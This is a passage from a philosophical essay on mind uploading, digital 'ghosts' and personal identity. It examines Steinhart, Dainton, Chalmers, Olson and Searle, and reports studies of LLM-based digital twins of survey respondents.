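Steinhart accepts the first premise and disputes the second. He defines psychological functions without mentioning any organ, and then leaves physiologists to find out where in the body they occur. For example, he defines learning as the formation of any new and lasting association between a stimulus and a response. By this definition, learning occurs in the gut and the immune system as well as the brain. He admits that the definition is simplistic. It is also very broad, because it treats any response as behaviour, and few people would call the release of antibodies behaviour.

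The gut has its own network of neurons, the enteric nervous system, sometimes called the "second brain". Steinhart says it has over 100 million neurons, arranged in layers, and all the known classes of messenger molecule found in the brain. Some of these neurons sense pressure and chemicals in the intestine, some control its movements, and others link the two. The network also has many of the mechanisms thought to underlie learning in the brain, although Steinhart concedes that their purpose in the gut is unclear. It can regulate digestion even after the vagus nerve, which connects it to the brain, is cut. It also secretes peptides that affect memory and learning in the brain. Steinhart is willing to say that the network knows how to digest food, and he sees no scientific reason to deny it psychological functions.

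His other main example is immunological memory. When a foreign substance, or antigen, first enters the body, immune cells called B-cells respond by mutating and competing until their population closely matches it. Their altered DNA specifies an antibody that fits the antigen. If the antigen returns, the response is faster and stronger, and a cowpox infection can prepare the body for smallpox. Steinhart argues that this is memory in the full sense, because the DNA represents a particular antigen, a similar antigen is enough to trigger the response, and the stored DNA records one organism's history.

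He argues more briefly that hormone glands outside the brain help to make people who they are, and that networks of genes inside cells carry out the lowest level of the body's computation. If all this is right, a brain transplant produces at best a hybrid, with Brown's brain and Robinson's gut, glands and immune system. Steinhart expects something worse, with Brownson going through seizures and years of psychosis before emerging as a new person who is neither Brown nor Robinson. Steinhart had promised to extrapolate from data, but no data cover such a case, and his account of Brownson's illness is as speculative as the thought experiments he criticizes as groundless.

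Steinhart also accepts that people who receive somebody else's intestines or blood remain the same people. An intestinal graft brings some of the donor's enteric neurons with it, so on his view the recipient should be a slight hybrid. He can reply that small replacements don't matter, as he says about small grafts of brain tissue. But then the gut may contribute very little to the psyche, and the brain could still carry nearly everything that makes Brown who he is.

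Steinhart anticipates the objection that nobody is aware of their immunological memories, and answers that people are unaware of many of their neural memories too. This is a reasonable defence if the question is who someone is, since unconscious memories may help to settle that. It helps much less with the question of what someone experiences, because a person who lost every trace of a childhood measles infection might feel exactly as before.

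### A diary and an animator

Steinhart (2007) turned from transplants to copies in *Survival as a Digital Ghost*. He calls a simulation of a particular human life a digital ghost, and it has two main components. The first is a diary, a database laid out like a spreadsheet, with a row for each moment and a column for each source of information, such as location, phone calls or heart rate. One column contains a model of the body, which might record only a pulse or describe every cell down to its molecules.

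The second component is the animator, a program that takes the diary up to a chosen day and tries to reconstruct what it was like to be that person then. It has to reproduce the person's failings too. A ghost called up at age 70 should have forgotten most of its childhood, even if the diary describes it in detail.

The simplest animator is a conversational interface to the diary. A better one might start with a generic psychological model and tune it to fit the diary. The most powerful would fully simulate the person's body, including the brain.

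Steinhart proposes a personalized Turing test for ghosts. In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a computer passes if it convinces the judge that it is human. In the personalized test, the judge is a relative, friend or colleague of a particular person, and the ghost passes if it convinces the judge that it is that person. A sister, unlike a stranger, could catch a ghost inventing a family holiday. But because the test only checks imitation, a ghost with no conscious experience might pass it.

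Steinhart (2006) describes how ghosts might develop. He says the exact timing is unimportant and that he is not trying to predict the future accurately.

- **Ten years ahead (2016):** Everyone receives a computer at birth to manage their diary. At regular "digital interviews", perhaps on birthdays, technicians record the person's joints, gait, face and voice. The ghost can answer typed questions about facts, such as where the person was born, but cannot pass even the ordinary Turing test.
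- **Twenty years ahead (2026):** A recorder worn like jewellery logs location, vital signs, purchases, keystrokes and speech. The ghost includes the person's genome and a rough copy of their immunological memory. Psychological tests help to tune its mind, as do video games in which the person shops for groceries or buys a car. It speaks in the person's voice, sees through cameras, and responds to any stimulus as the person would have done.
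- **Fifty years ahead (2056):** Implanted chips and electrodes supply data for a new model of the brain every day. The simulated organs work almost exactly like the real ones, with muscles modelled down to the cell. The ghost can run a mile in virtual reality and feel the pain of it.

Steinhart asserts that the ghost of 2056 is "conscious exactly as you were conscious", but he doesn't argue for it. He says the ghost knows what its muscles feel like because it models them in great detail, but a program could contain every fact about a muscle and feel nothing.

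Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance would fill the gap if the ghost had the same organization as the person's brain, but the ghost might not. Its software builds a model of the brain from genes, scans, electrode recordings and years of observed behaviour, and a model could fit all these data and still have a different causal structure from the brain's. Steinhart also does not claim that the ghost of 2026 is fully conscious, although it already responds to everything as the person would. He evidently thinks internal detail matters, but he does not say how much a conscious ghost would need.

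### Digital ghosts in 2026

Twenty years ago, Steinhart expected the ghosts of 2026 to have a "symbolic intellect", which reasons with explicit symbols and is hard to tune to an individual. Today's nearest equivalents use large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text. They hold conversations at least as well as he imagined, but they are hard to tune to an individual, as he predicted.

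Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, and built an agent to represent each one. According to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, an AI interviewer spent two hours asking each participant about their life and their views on controversial issues, and based follow-up questions on the answers. The team put each transcript in the matching agent's memory and also had a language model assess it from the point of view of an expert such as a social psychologist or an economist.

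The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. People do not always answer such questions the same way twice, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency over two weeks. The agents scored 0.85, where 1 means an agent matched the participant's answers as well as the participant reproduced them.

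In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues report scores of 0.83 for agents built from interviews, 0.82 for agents built from surveys and 0.86 for agents built from both. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives further results from this version, including 0.80 on a personality inventory and 0.66 on economic games. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey, so agents could reach most of the headline score without an interview.

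Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They made a person's "digital twin" by giving a language model all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and asked the twins the same questions.

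Their accuracy measure is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answers and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation shows whether people with higher scores also have twins with higher scores.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
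| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, but Peng and colleagues compare the improved correlation to the one between height and intelligence. The twins also tended to be stereotyped and too rational.

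*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) found a related problem with personality questionnaires. Models often stayed close to what people in general would answer, which keeps the average error low without capturing any particular person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

Even perfect scores would show only that the twins had copied people's answers. The twins in Peng and colleagues' main comparison all use the same kind of language model and differ only in the text it receives. No part of a twin corresponds to a particular neuron in the person's brain, let alone to a cell in the gut or the immune system. In Steinhart's scheme, the twins are middling animators, with a generic psychology adjusted to fit a diary. Even if the underlying model had experiences, we would have no reason to think they resembled those of the person it was imitating. Like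 the diary used to train a chatbot of a dead person, the text given to the model lacks the information needed to reproduce the person's brain.

### Persons as bodies

Steinhart's 2012 commentary on Chalmers adds little to the case for conscious uploads, because it is mostly about theology and metaphysics. He asks who designed the designer of the universe, and imagines a series of gods, each a computer that designs a better one. He also wonders what laws uploaded people would live under, and whether superintelligent machines would edit out their lust and aggression. He assumes that uploading is technically possible, and links consciousness to Chalmers's own interests in the philosophy of mind.

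In *Your Digital Afterlives*, Steinhart (2014) again presents successive generations of ghosts and again denies that they are a prophecy. By this time, however, he regards ghosts as a limited form of survival. In his chapter summaries for the book, he calls them "merely archival" and says that they have no lives of their own. He says a new life requires body-uploading, in which a scanner destroys the body while recording it in molecular detail, and a computer then runs an exact digital copy in an earthlike simulated environment.

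Steinhart gives a short argument that such a copy is possible. Every cell is finitely complex, so a finite machine can simulate it exactly. A body is a finite network of cells, so a finite machine can simulate the body exactly too. The argument assumes that cells are finitely complex, but it may not need to. Cannon (2016), in *Review of Your Digital Afterlives by Eric Steinhart*, points out that a computer could still simulate an infinitely complex body well enough for practical purposes if the finest details did not matter to us. The more serious limitation is that the argument concerns only what a computer could calculate, so someone who believes that experience depends on living tissue can accept every step and still doubt that the simulation would have experiences.

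The book identifies the person with the whole body, and the mind with the body's information-processing part, which includes the brain, the rest of the nervous system, the immune system and the molecular circuits of every cell. In 2001, Steinhart doubted that the genetic networks inside cells were truly cognitive, but he now holds that cells have minds. *Heavenly Computation* (Proudfoot, 2016) quotes him as saying that the human mind is "the sum of the minds of all the cells in the body". It is hard to see how trillions of cell minds could combine into a single subject with a single experience, such as a headache.

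Steinhart avoids the question of whether an upload is the same person by denying that anyone is ever the same person from one moment to the next. On his view, a life is a process extended in time, like a film, and each momentary body is a frame. Earlier and later bodies are counterparts but not identical.

Steinhart (2017), in *Digital Afterlives*, applies this to a man called Fallen, who dies in the scanner, and his digital copy, Risen. Fallen's biological life ends, but the program his body was running continues in Risen, and Steinhart thinks this is enough for Fallen to live again. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Proudfoot objects that if Risen is not identical to Fallen, it is unclear why facts about Risen should make it true that Fallen will live again.

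The answer cannot settle whether Risen feels anything. Steinhart writes that a replica of a living thing is itself alive, and in the 2014 book he says that uploaded people will enjoy eating and appreciate fine wine. Proudfoot calls this "illicit anthropomorphism", because the digital body is only a representation of a body. Her objection is fair to the extent that Steinhart has not argued that it is more than that. A replica made of cells would certainly be alive, but people disagree about whether software can be a replica in that sense. Chalmers, by contrast, does argue that consciousness, unlike wetness, carries over to a simulation.

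### Part of the mind or an influence on it?

Much of Steinhart's evidence shows that the body affects the brain, which is compatible with the view that the brain alone produces experience. Sunlight affects what people see, but the sun is not part of anyone's mind. A peptide from the gut might similarly alter a person's memory without being part of the mind. In 2001, Steinhart distinguished the claim that a brain realizes a particular psyche only when it is in a particular body from the stronger claim that other organs realize part of the psyche themselves, and he argued for the stronger claim.

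Steinhart's main argument is that the gut and the immune system perform the same kinds of computation as the brain. If computation gives the brain psychological functions, it should give them to these other systems too. But even if the gut has psychological functions, they need not contribute to the person's experience. When two people talk, their brains perform the same kinds of computation and constantly affect each other, yet the two people still have separate experiences.

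Steinhart could reply that the gut and the brain are much more closely connected than two people are. But he also emphasizes that the gut can manage digestion without the vagus nerve, which makes it look like a separate system that exchanges signals with the brain. Surgeons used to cut the vagus nerve to treat stomach ulcers, and their patients remained conscious.

Consider another replacement, in which engineers swap someone's gut for a device that plays back a recording, sending the brain exactly the same nerve signals and hormones at the same times. The brain would go through the same states as before, and the person would report the same feelings of hunger and nausea. One might conclude that the gut only influenced experience.

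But this test would also classify the visual cortex as merely an influence, a conclusion few people would accept. If engineers replaced the visual cortex with a recording that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain, the person's reports would stay the same. A functionalist can object that a proper replacement must also respond as the original organ would have if events had gone differently, which a recording cannot do. For the visual cortex, that probably requires something about as intricate as the cortex itself, but nobody has shown that a replacement for the gut would have to be as intricate as the gut.

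Chalmers can accept either answer. His principle covers whatever organization determines how a system is disposed to behave, whether inside or outside the skull. He allows for replacing glia on these grounds, and his timetable for emulation includes a century for the body and its surroundings. If parts of the gut or the immune system turned out to matter, he could include them too. An upload that lacked them might then differ from the original in its experience because it was an incomplete copy, rather than because it was made of silicon.

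Steinhart sometimes asks for less than a molecular copy of the body. In *Conversation with Steinhart on Life after Death*, an interview with the philosopher Michael Sudduth, he says that a machine equivalent to a brain must be embedded in something equivalent to a body, and gives a robot or a virtual world as examples. Since a robot has no B-cells, this requirement is weaker. It fits his evidence better and would be much easier to meet. By his count, the immune system has about a trillion cells, more than ten times the number of neurons in the brain. Engineers would have to simulate all of them if they are part of the mind, as the 2014 book maintains. If the cells only influence experience, a much simpler model that sent the brain the right signals could replace them.

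## Dainton's doubt that running a program produces experience

Steinhart assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a body would feel what the body felt. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton takes seriously the possibility that it would feel nothing, because running a program may be unable to produce experience. His main subject is whether we might be living in a simulation, and he argues that this could be likely even if no computer is ever conscious.

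### Soft and hard simulations

Dainton calls an experience "simulated" if somebody produces it by non-standard methods and with some control over what it is like, so a simulated toothache really hurts. A soft simulation is a stream of consciousness that a computer generates by running a program, and a hard simulation is one that somebody produces by tampering with the neurons that normally generate experience.

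Dainton's example of a hard simulation imagines implants that stimulate the sensory areas of a person's brain and others that detect the movements she intends to make. She could then lie still on a couch and have the full experience of flying a plane through a mountain pass. The implants might also temporarily replace her memories so that she believed she was an experienced pilot.

Dainton, in *Natural evil* (2019), points to early steps in this direction. Cochlear implants already send signals along the auditory nerve, and a paralysed woman, Jan Scheuermann, has steered a simulated F-35 fighter jet using two probes on her motor cortex. These devices do only a tiny part of what a complete hard simulation would require. But their designers did not have to work out how matter produces experience, because the patient's brain produces it.

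An upload would be a soft simulation, so Dainton's doubts about software apply to it. A hard simulation needs a living brain, so it would not help anyone who hopes to outlive their body.

In a footnote, Dainton allows that the two kinds may overlap, because a combination of neurons and artificial parts might sustain the consciousness of future people. Chalmers's Joe, whose brain is partly silicon, is one such case. We can call him a mixture without knowing whether the silicon contributes anything to what he feels.

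### What functionalism leaves out

If functionalists are right, a computer with the causal organization of a human mind must be conscious. Dainton accepts this inference but rejects functionalism. He thinks it ignores the intrinsic felt qualities that make something an experience. One could list everything that causes a toothache and everything it makes people do without mentioning how it hurts. Some functionalists reply that these qualities are irrelevant or illusory, but Dainton finds their arguments heroic but unpersuasive. If functionalism is false, he concludes, there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that a computer simulation of a mind would be conscious.

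This brief statement of a familiar objection will not persuade committed functionalists. Its conclusion is also modest, since without the guarantee a simulation might or might not be conscious. Which is more likely depends on what replaces functionalism.

Dainton considers three replacements. The first is Descartes's dualism, which he thinks offers perhaps the most secure defence against the idea that computers could be conscious. But a dualist who cannot explain why souls attach themselves to brains is in a weak position to say that they would never attach themselves to computers.

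The second is Chalmers's nonreductive functionalism, which holds that laws of nature link experience to organization. If this is true, a faithful simulation would be conscious. Dainton calls the view at best a possible solution and does not discuss Chalmers's neuron-replacement arguments for it.

The third is a materialism that takes felt qualities to be real and identifies them with some material properties. Human-type consciousness might then require a human-type brain, or at least a similar biological system. Dainton admits that we do not know which physical processes in the brain produce experience, so he cannot rule out that the same processes could occur in silicon chips. But he thinks that if materialism is true, this possibility is probably "quite remote".

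He does not say why conscious silicon should be a remote possibility, and ignorance about which processes matter might seem a better reason for having no opinion. But his estimate has some merit. Someone who knew that a lump of iron attracted nails, but not why, would be right to doubt that a wooden copy of the same shape would do the same. Iron and wood differ in countless ways, and shape is only one candidate for the property that matters. A brain and a chip also differ in countless ways. Chalmers would answer that, in the case of brains and chips, his thought experiments give us evidence that organization is the property that matters. A materialist's view of how remote conscious silicon is should therefore depend on how well those thought experiments withstand criticism.

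By 2019, Dainton was more even-handed. In *Natural evil* he divides these artificial worlds into Type-1 simulations, where a machine generates the experience, and Type-2 simulations, where a machine controls a brain that generates it. He says philosophers of mind are "hopelessly divided" over whether Type-1 simulations are possible. He does not see computing power as a serious obstacle, because he estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the best supercomputers of the time were already in that range.

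### The simulation argument without conscious software

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, argues that we may be living in a simulation. Dainton introduces the argument with an example in which ten people sit in separate rooms, each watching what looks like the same soap opera. One sees real actors, and the other nine see computer-generated images indistinguishable from them. With only the screen to go on, each viewer should think there is a one in ten chance that the actors are real. Similarly, if future computers generate lives that seem, from the inside, to take place in the early twenty-first century, and these greatly outnumber the real ones, anyone who seems to be living such a life should conclude that it is probably simulated.

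Bostrom thought the numbers could easily become large enough. By his rough estimate, a computer with the mass of a planet could run through the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. As Dainton reports it, Bostrom concludes that at least one of the following is true:

1. Humanity will almost certainly die out soon or never develop powerful simulation technology.
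2. Our descendants will almost certainly not use this technology to simulate their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Dainton points out that someone who thinks running a program produces no experience can deny all three. On that view, our descendants might survive, build the computers and simulate their ancestors constantly, but none of the simulated ancestors would be conscious. Since we are conscious, we could not be among them. Bostrom openly assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, so this is not a flaw in his reasoning, but anyone who wants to use his argument needs a case for that assumption.

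Hard simulations let Dainton restate the simulation argument without assuming that running a program produces experience. Few people would want to spend a whole life in somebody else's past, so he counts days instead of lives. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so that year contained just over 2 × 10¹² days of real experience. He supposes that hard simulations become commonplace, that humanity lasts for another 10,000 generations of ten billion people each, and that everyone spends one day of their life in a simulation of 2002. That makes 10¹⁴ simulated days, or about fifty for every real one. Anyone who seems to be living through a day in 2002 would then have about a one in fifty chance of really being in 2002.

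He also gives a more optimistic version, in which humanity lasts much longer and has a larger population:

| Future generations | People in each | Who takes the trip | Simulated days of 2002 | Simulated days per real day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 billion | everyone | 10¹⁴ | 50 |
| 1 million | 100 billion | everyone | 10¹⁷ | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 100 billion | one person in 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 50 |

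The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on which years people choose to visit. A person who lives for eighty years and takes one such trip spends about one day in 29,000 in a simulation, so simulated days would be very rare in human history as a whole. They outnumber the real days of 2002 only because everybody visits that year. If the travellers in the first row spread their trips evenly over a hundred years, there would be one simulated day of 2002 for every two real ones. Dainton suggests that the early twenty-first century might be popular because people may want to experience what it was like to realize for the first time that one's life could be a simulation. Nobody knows whether this would attract a hundred trillion visitors.

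A materialist might also object that a brain so full of implants would no longer produce experience. Dainton thinks this unlikely, because the implants would only control when neurons fire and would not replace them. He adds that a drug that put people into a vivid dream, together with a little reading beforehand about the period they wished to visit, might produce the same results without implants. No theory of mind seems to exclude that, since people already have dreams.

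If Dainton is right, the possibility that we live in a simulation doesn't support the view that uploads would be conscious, since everybody in the simulation could be a living human being connected to a computer. In *Natural evil*, he suggests that some religious believers nevertheless have a reason to reconsider any doubts about conscious machines. A believer who is certain that God is good may be troubled by earthquakes and childhood cancer, but if our world is a simulation, its fallible programmers are to blame for these. However, Dainton explains that programmers could also build such a world by connecting human brains to a machine, so the believer can blame them and still doubt that machines can be conscious.

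Dainton returned to the subject in *On Singularities and Simulations*, his 2012 commentary on Chalmers. According to Awret, much of it examines whether we are already uploaded inhabitants of a virtual world, and concludes that this may be considerably more likely than it seems. Chalmers had argued elsewhere that tables and chairs would still exist in such a world, and that we would only be wrong about what they were ultimately made of. As Chalmers describes it, Dainton's objection is that the structure of a computation isn't enough to make a simulated world really spatial, because the underlying processes must themselves be arranged in space in the right way.

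Chalmers considers this the best way to resist his argument. He replies that relativity and quantum mechanics have already cast doubt on whether our own world contains space as we intuitively conceive it. We still talk about space, and mean by it whatever plays the relevant role in physics and in producing our experience. Something in a simulation could play that role too.

The reply is persuasive about space but would not help much with experience. People can discover that space is not what they thought and still use the word for whatever plays the same role. On Dainton's view, we know a toothache by how it feels as well as by the role it plays. Chalmers would agree, which is why he needs a separate argument that simulations can be conscious.

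### The self as a capacity for experience

Hard simulations also raise the question of whether a person still exists while she is in one. Suppose a child in the twenty-second century has a history lesson in which she spends a few hours as an ordinary person of our time, with no memory of her own life. Many philosophers think that personal identity consists in psychological continuity, which means that a later person is you if their memories, beliefs and character derive from yours in the right way. On some versions of this view, she would not survive such a sudden break in memory. Dainton thinks she could, because her survival depends on whether her consciousness continues.

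Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (2005), defend this idea using a puzzle from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If a machine were about to exchange your memories and character with a stranger's, you might expect to wake up in the stranger's body. But suppose someone tells you only that tomorrow they will wipe your memories, give you a stranger's, and then torture you. You would probably still dread the torture, although the same thing happens to your body and brain in both stories. Dainton and Bayne explain the conflict by distinguishing psychological continuity from phenomenal continuity, the way each moment of experience flows into the next. They hold that identity depends on phenomenal continuity.

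Dainton develops this into a full theory in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008). Uzgalis's (2008) review of the book describes two thought experiments from its opening chapter. In one, non-biological devices replace all of your cells, one after another, while you remain conscious. Dainton says you would survive but would no longer be an animal, so people cannot simply be animals of a certain kind. In the other, engineers build exact physical replicas of you. The replicas are conscious and psychologically indistinguishable from you, and Dainton takes this to show that psychological continuity is not what keeps a person in existence.

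Dainton holds that a person must have the capacity to be conscious but need not always be using it. This explains how the same person can lose consciousness every night and wake up in the morning. If a person were an uninterrupted stream of experience, a new person would wake up each day. In *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, Dainton (2015) goes further, holding that subjects of experience are nothing more than such capacities, a view he calls the C-theory. Your capacities to see and to hear belong to one subject because they can contribute to a single stream, in which you experience the sight and the sound together and not merely at the same moment.

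A similar test connects the person who falls asleep with the one who wakes. In Chalmers's summary, experiences before and after sleep are "C-continuous" if they would have belonged to a single stream had the systems in between been conscious throughout. Experiences on either side of a dreamless sleep meet this condition because the sleeping brain could have produced experience the whole time.

Dainton also considers a case in which exact duplicates very rapidly replace all of someone's neurons. He compares this to the rail that supplies electricity to an underground train. The rail can carry a continuous electrical potential between two stations whether it is one long piece or several short pieces laid end to end. Similarly, the person survives as long as there is an unbroken potential for continuous consciousness, even if the parts that support it change.

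This explains why Dainton thinks a person can survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading. At every stage of gradual uploading, there is a working system that is conscious or could be. In destructive uploading, only slices of the brain and a stored description of it exist for a time, and neither could produce experience. The computer may well be conscious when it starts up, but no stream of experience could have run from the brain to the computer, so the upload is a new person.

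This verdict depends on the question Dainton raised in 2002, because gradual uploading preserves the person only if the replacement parts can sustain experience. In a passage that Uzgalis quotes, Dainton writes in the 2008 book that one would survive with unchanged capacities for experience "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates". This claim is conditional, so it is consistent with thinking that a lump of silicates would have no such capacities. If it has none, gradual uploading removes the patient's capacity for experience bit by bit. On Dainton's theory, the patient then dies at some point in the operation, although the voice from the operating table reports that all is well.

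### Is continuity enough?

Uzgalis argues that Dainton's theory has the same problems as the theories Dainton rejects. Many people probably have the same range of potential experiences, so if Dainton refuses to appeal to causal connections, Uzgalis says, he cannot explain why the person who wakes up in your bed, rather than a neighbour, continues your stream of consciousness. Uzgalis also thinks replicas are as much of a problem for Dainton as for believers in psychological continuity.

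Dainton gives part of an answer in his 2015 paper, where he says that the identity of a capacity depends on the kinds of experience it produces, what triggers it, and its particular physical basis. Two neighbours with exactly similar capacities would therefore not share them, because they have different brains. The same applies to a replica, which also has a different brain. But this makes the brain's physical history more important than one might expect in an experience-based theory of the self.

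Dainton builds subjects out of experiences, or capacities for experiences, that can occur together in one consciousness. *The identity of experiences and the identity of the subject* raises the more basic objection that experiences can occur together in this way only if they already have a common subject, in which case the theory is circular.

Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes whole brain emulation, has published an essay against stream-based theories in general. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* points to medical cases that ought to destroy the stream of consciousness, though people still treat the patient as the same person. It proposes that identity depends on the memories someone has at a given moment, not on continuity over time. Dainton can accept that a person survives most interruptions to the stream, because an anaesthetized brain keeps its capacity for experience.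 A defender of destructive uploading might reply that a stored scan has that capacity too, since someone could run it. The best response is probably that the scan is only a set of instructions for building something conscious, whereas the anaesthetized brain is already built. It is much less clear which of the two a brain frozen for later revival resembles.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who also contributed to the 2012 symposium, doubt that anyone could survive uploading of either kind. According to Chalmers, they object that destructive uploading would require the person to jump through space. Someone might be in a biological body in Australia at one moment and an upload in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between, and they say that objects do not behave like this.

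Chalmers answers that some do. Yale University moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century, and it is easy to imagine a decree moving it there instantly. A database can also move from one computer to another. But few people would say the same of a dog, and it is not obvious that people are more like universities than like dogs. Chalmers argues that Corabi and Schneider cannot exempt people by calling them fundamental entities, because their argument is supposed to work for materialists, who think that people are made of smaller things. But dogs are also made of smaller things, so this point does not show that people are more like universities.

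Corabi and Schneider object that gradual uploading still involves a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure, because a working system is present throughout and any transfer of the person happens one neuron at a time.

Corabi and Schneider also suggest that one could gradually upload the same person to two places at once, which would give two people an equal claim to be the original. Chalmers doubts that this is as easy as it sounds. At the beginning, the uploaded 1 per cent has to work with the other 99 per cent, which is still in the patient's head. A second copy of that 1 per cent would either be a backup with no influence on the brain, and so not part of the patient, or be connected to the brain as well, in which case the brain and both copies would form a single system. He allows that the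 system might later split into two, which would be like dividing a conscious person's brain in half. He thinks it most natural to say that the patient would then survive in a way that falls short of identity but preserves much of what we care about. Brain division would raise the same problem even if uploading were impossible.

### Copies and originals

Making two copies is much easier by scanning. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines that two Wittgenstein societies have a scan of the philosopher's brain made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because questioning Wittgenstein himself would be unkind. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract tourists. Both load the scan into a computer in exactly the same way, so it is hard to see how one could get a replica and the other the original. Nor could both get the original,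 because one person cannot be two people.

A common solution is that you survive as an upload only if nobody makes a second one. Olson finds this arbitrary. If the rule also applied to nondestructive uploading, Martians could end his existence in the middle of a sentence by secretly scanning his brain and running the result. A different man would then finish the sentence, and neither he nor anyone else would notice the change.

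People might instead be patterns, which can exist in many places at once. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this sort, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Olson replies that people change, for instance when they fall asleep, but patterns do not. If someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the arrangement of the chairs changes, but the square itself does not become circular.

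Olson believes the underlying problem is that people seem to be material things, organisms or perhaps brains, and sending a description of a material thing down a wire does not send the thing itself. He concedes that gradual uploading is harder to argue against, since it seems to leave no way to construct a case like Wittgenstein's. But he doubts that anyone believes in gradual uploading without also believing in the all-at-once kind, and he finds it hard to see what could explain the difference. Dainton does accept only the gradual kind, and he explains the difference with the C-theory, on which the potential for consciousness continues through gradual uploading but lapses when the upload happens all at once.

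Olson and Dainton still disagree about what gradual uploading would produce. If Olson is right that people are organisms, the upload cannot be the patient, because the patient was once an embryo and no computer ever was. Dainton uses a thought experiment about replacing cells to argue that a continuing stream of consciousness matters more than remaining an organism. Someone who did not already find this obvious might say that, in the same case, an animal slowly dies and is replaced by a conscious machine that remembers being that animal.

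### Chalmers's reply to Dainton

In the 2010 article, Chalmers gave one argument that a person would survive destructive uploading and one that he would not. If an upload made while the original is alive is somebody else, killing the original can hardly turn the upload into him, so destructive uploading is fatal. On the other hand, a person who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month seems to survive every month, and so to survive the whole process. If speeding up the process makes no difference, he should survive destructive uploading too. Awret observes that the two arguments cannot both be right. Dainton's theory would resolve the conflict by explaining why a very fast replacement might preserve a person when scanning and rebuilding does not.

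Chalmers agreed that gradual uploading is at least as safe as destructive uploading, and quite possibly safer. He had also called continuity of consciousness our best guide to identity, but Dainton thought this was hard to reconcile with two views Chalmers was sympathetic to. One is that identity is a further fact, beyond all the facts about bodies and experiences. The other is the deflationary view that there are no deep facts about survival. If continuity determines identity, there seems to be no room for either view.

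Chalmers replies that even the best guide to identity can be fallible, since it is at least conceivable that one soul replaces another in the middle of an unbroken stream of consciousness. He is also unsure about Dainton's account of sleep. Dainton asks whether the experiences before and after a gap would have belonged to a single stream without the gap, but the gap itself might affect who wakes up. Chalmers thinks that if identity is a further fact, someone might survive even destructive uploading, although science and philosophy may never be able to find out.

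He finds the deflationary view somewhat more attractive. In its moderate form, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, your connections to a later person give you some reason to care about what happens to them, whether or not they are strictly you. Chalmers leans towards an extreme form, in which no such connection gives you any special reason for the concern people have about their own future. He thinks continuity seems important mainly because we take it as evidence of a deeper kind of survival. The psychologist Susan Blackmore holds a similar view and enjoys it. She writes in *She won't be me* (2012) that each self lasts only as long as a moment of consciousness, and that living with this means "being constantly willing to disappear".

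On this view, uploading need not be worse than going to sleep if people come to care about their uploads as they now care about their future selves. Chalmers admits that he cannot stop caring about his own future in the ordinary way, whether or not he has a reason to.

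## Theories on which consciousness needs living or brain-like matter

Dainton thinks that conscious silicon is a remote possibility if materialism is true, but he does not say what silicon would lack. Biological naturalists start from the fact that everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive and has a nervous system, and they ask which feature of living brains makes them conscious. Searle speaks generally of the brain's causal powers. Later writers have suggested metabolism, the chemistry of synapses and large-scale electrical rhythms. An upload might lack all of these, no matter how well it imitated the person.

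### Searle on the powers of brains

In *Consciousness*, Searle treats experience as a biological phenomenon like digestion or photosynthesis. He holds that brain processes cause it and that it is a state of the brain, roughly as being liquid is a state of water. He calls this view "biological naturalism" and offers it as an alternative to both dualism and materialism.

Searle's best-known argument against the idea that a program could think dates from 1980. He imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he would understand no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

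Some defenders of AI replied that a program could instead simulate the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to what an upload would do. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, until Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce a mind.

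Searle argues that a program is only a pattern of steps, which people could run on silicon chips, on water pipes or with pencil and paper. If running the program were enough for a mind, all of these would have minds, which he finds absurd. He holds that a mind requires causal powers equal to a brain's, and that a machine would get those powers from its physical make-up.

The obvious reply to Searle's water-pipe example is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man operating it does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the pipes and carry out every step in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. But Chalmers accepts a very similar case, in which a clerk's paper records have experiences that the clerk does not share. Searle's example will mainly persuade people who already find it absurd that a system of pipes could be conscious. The example is also about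 understanding, and a creature could be in pain without understanding anything.

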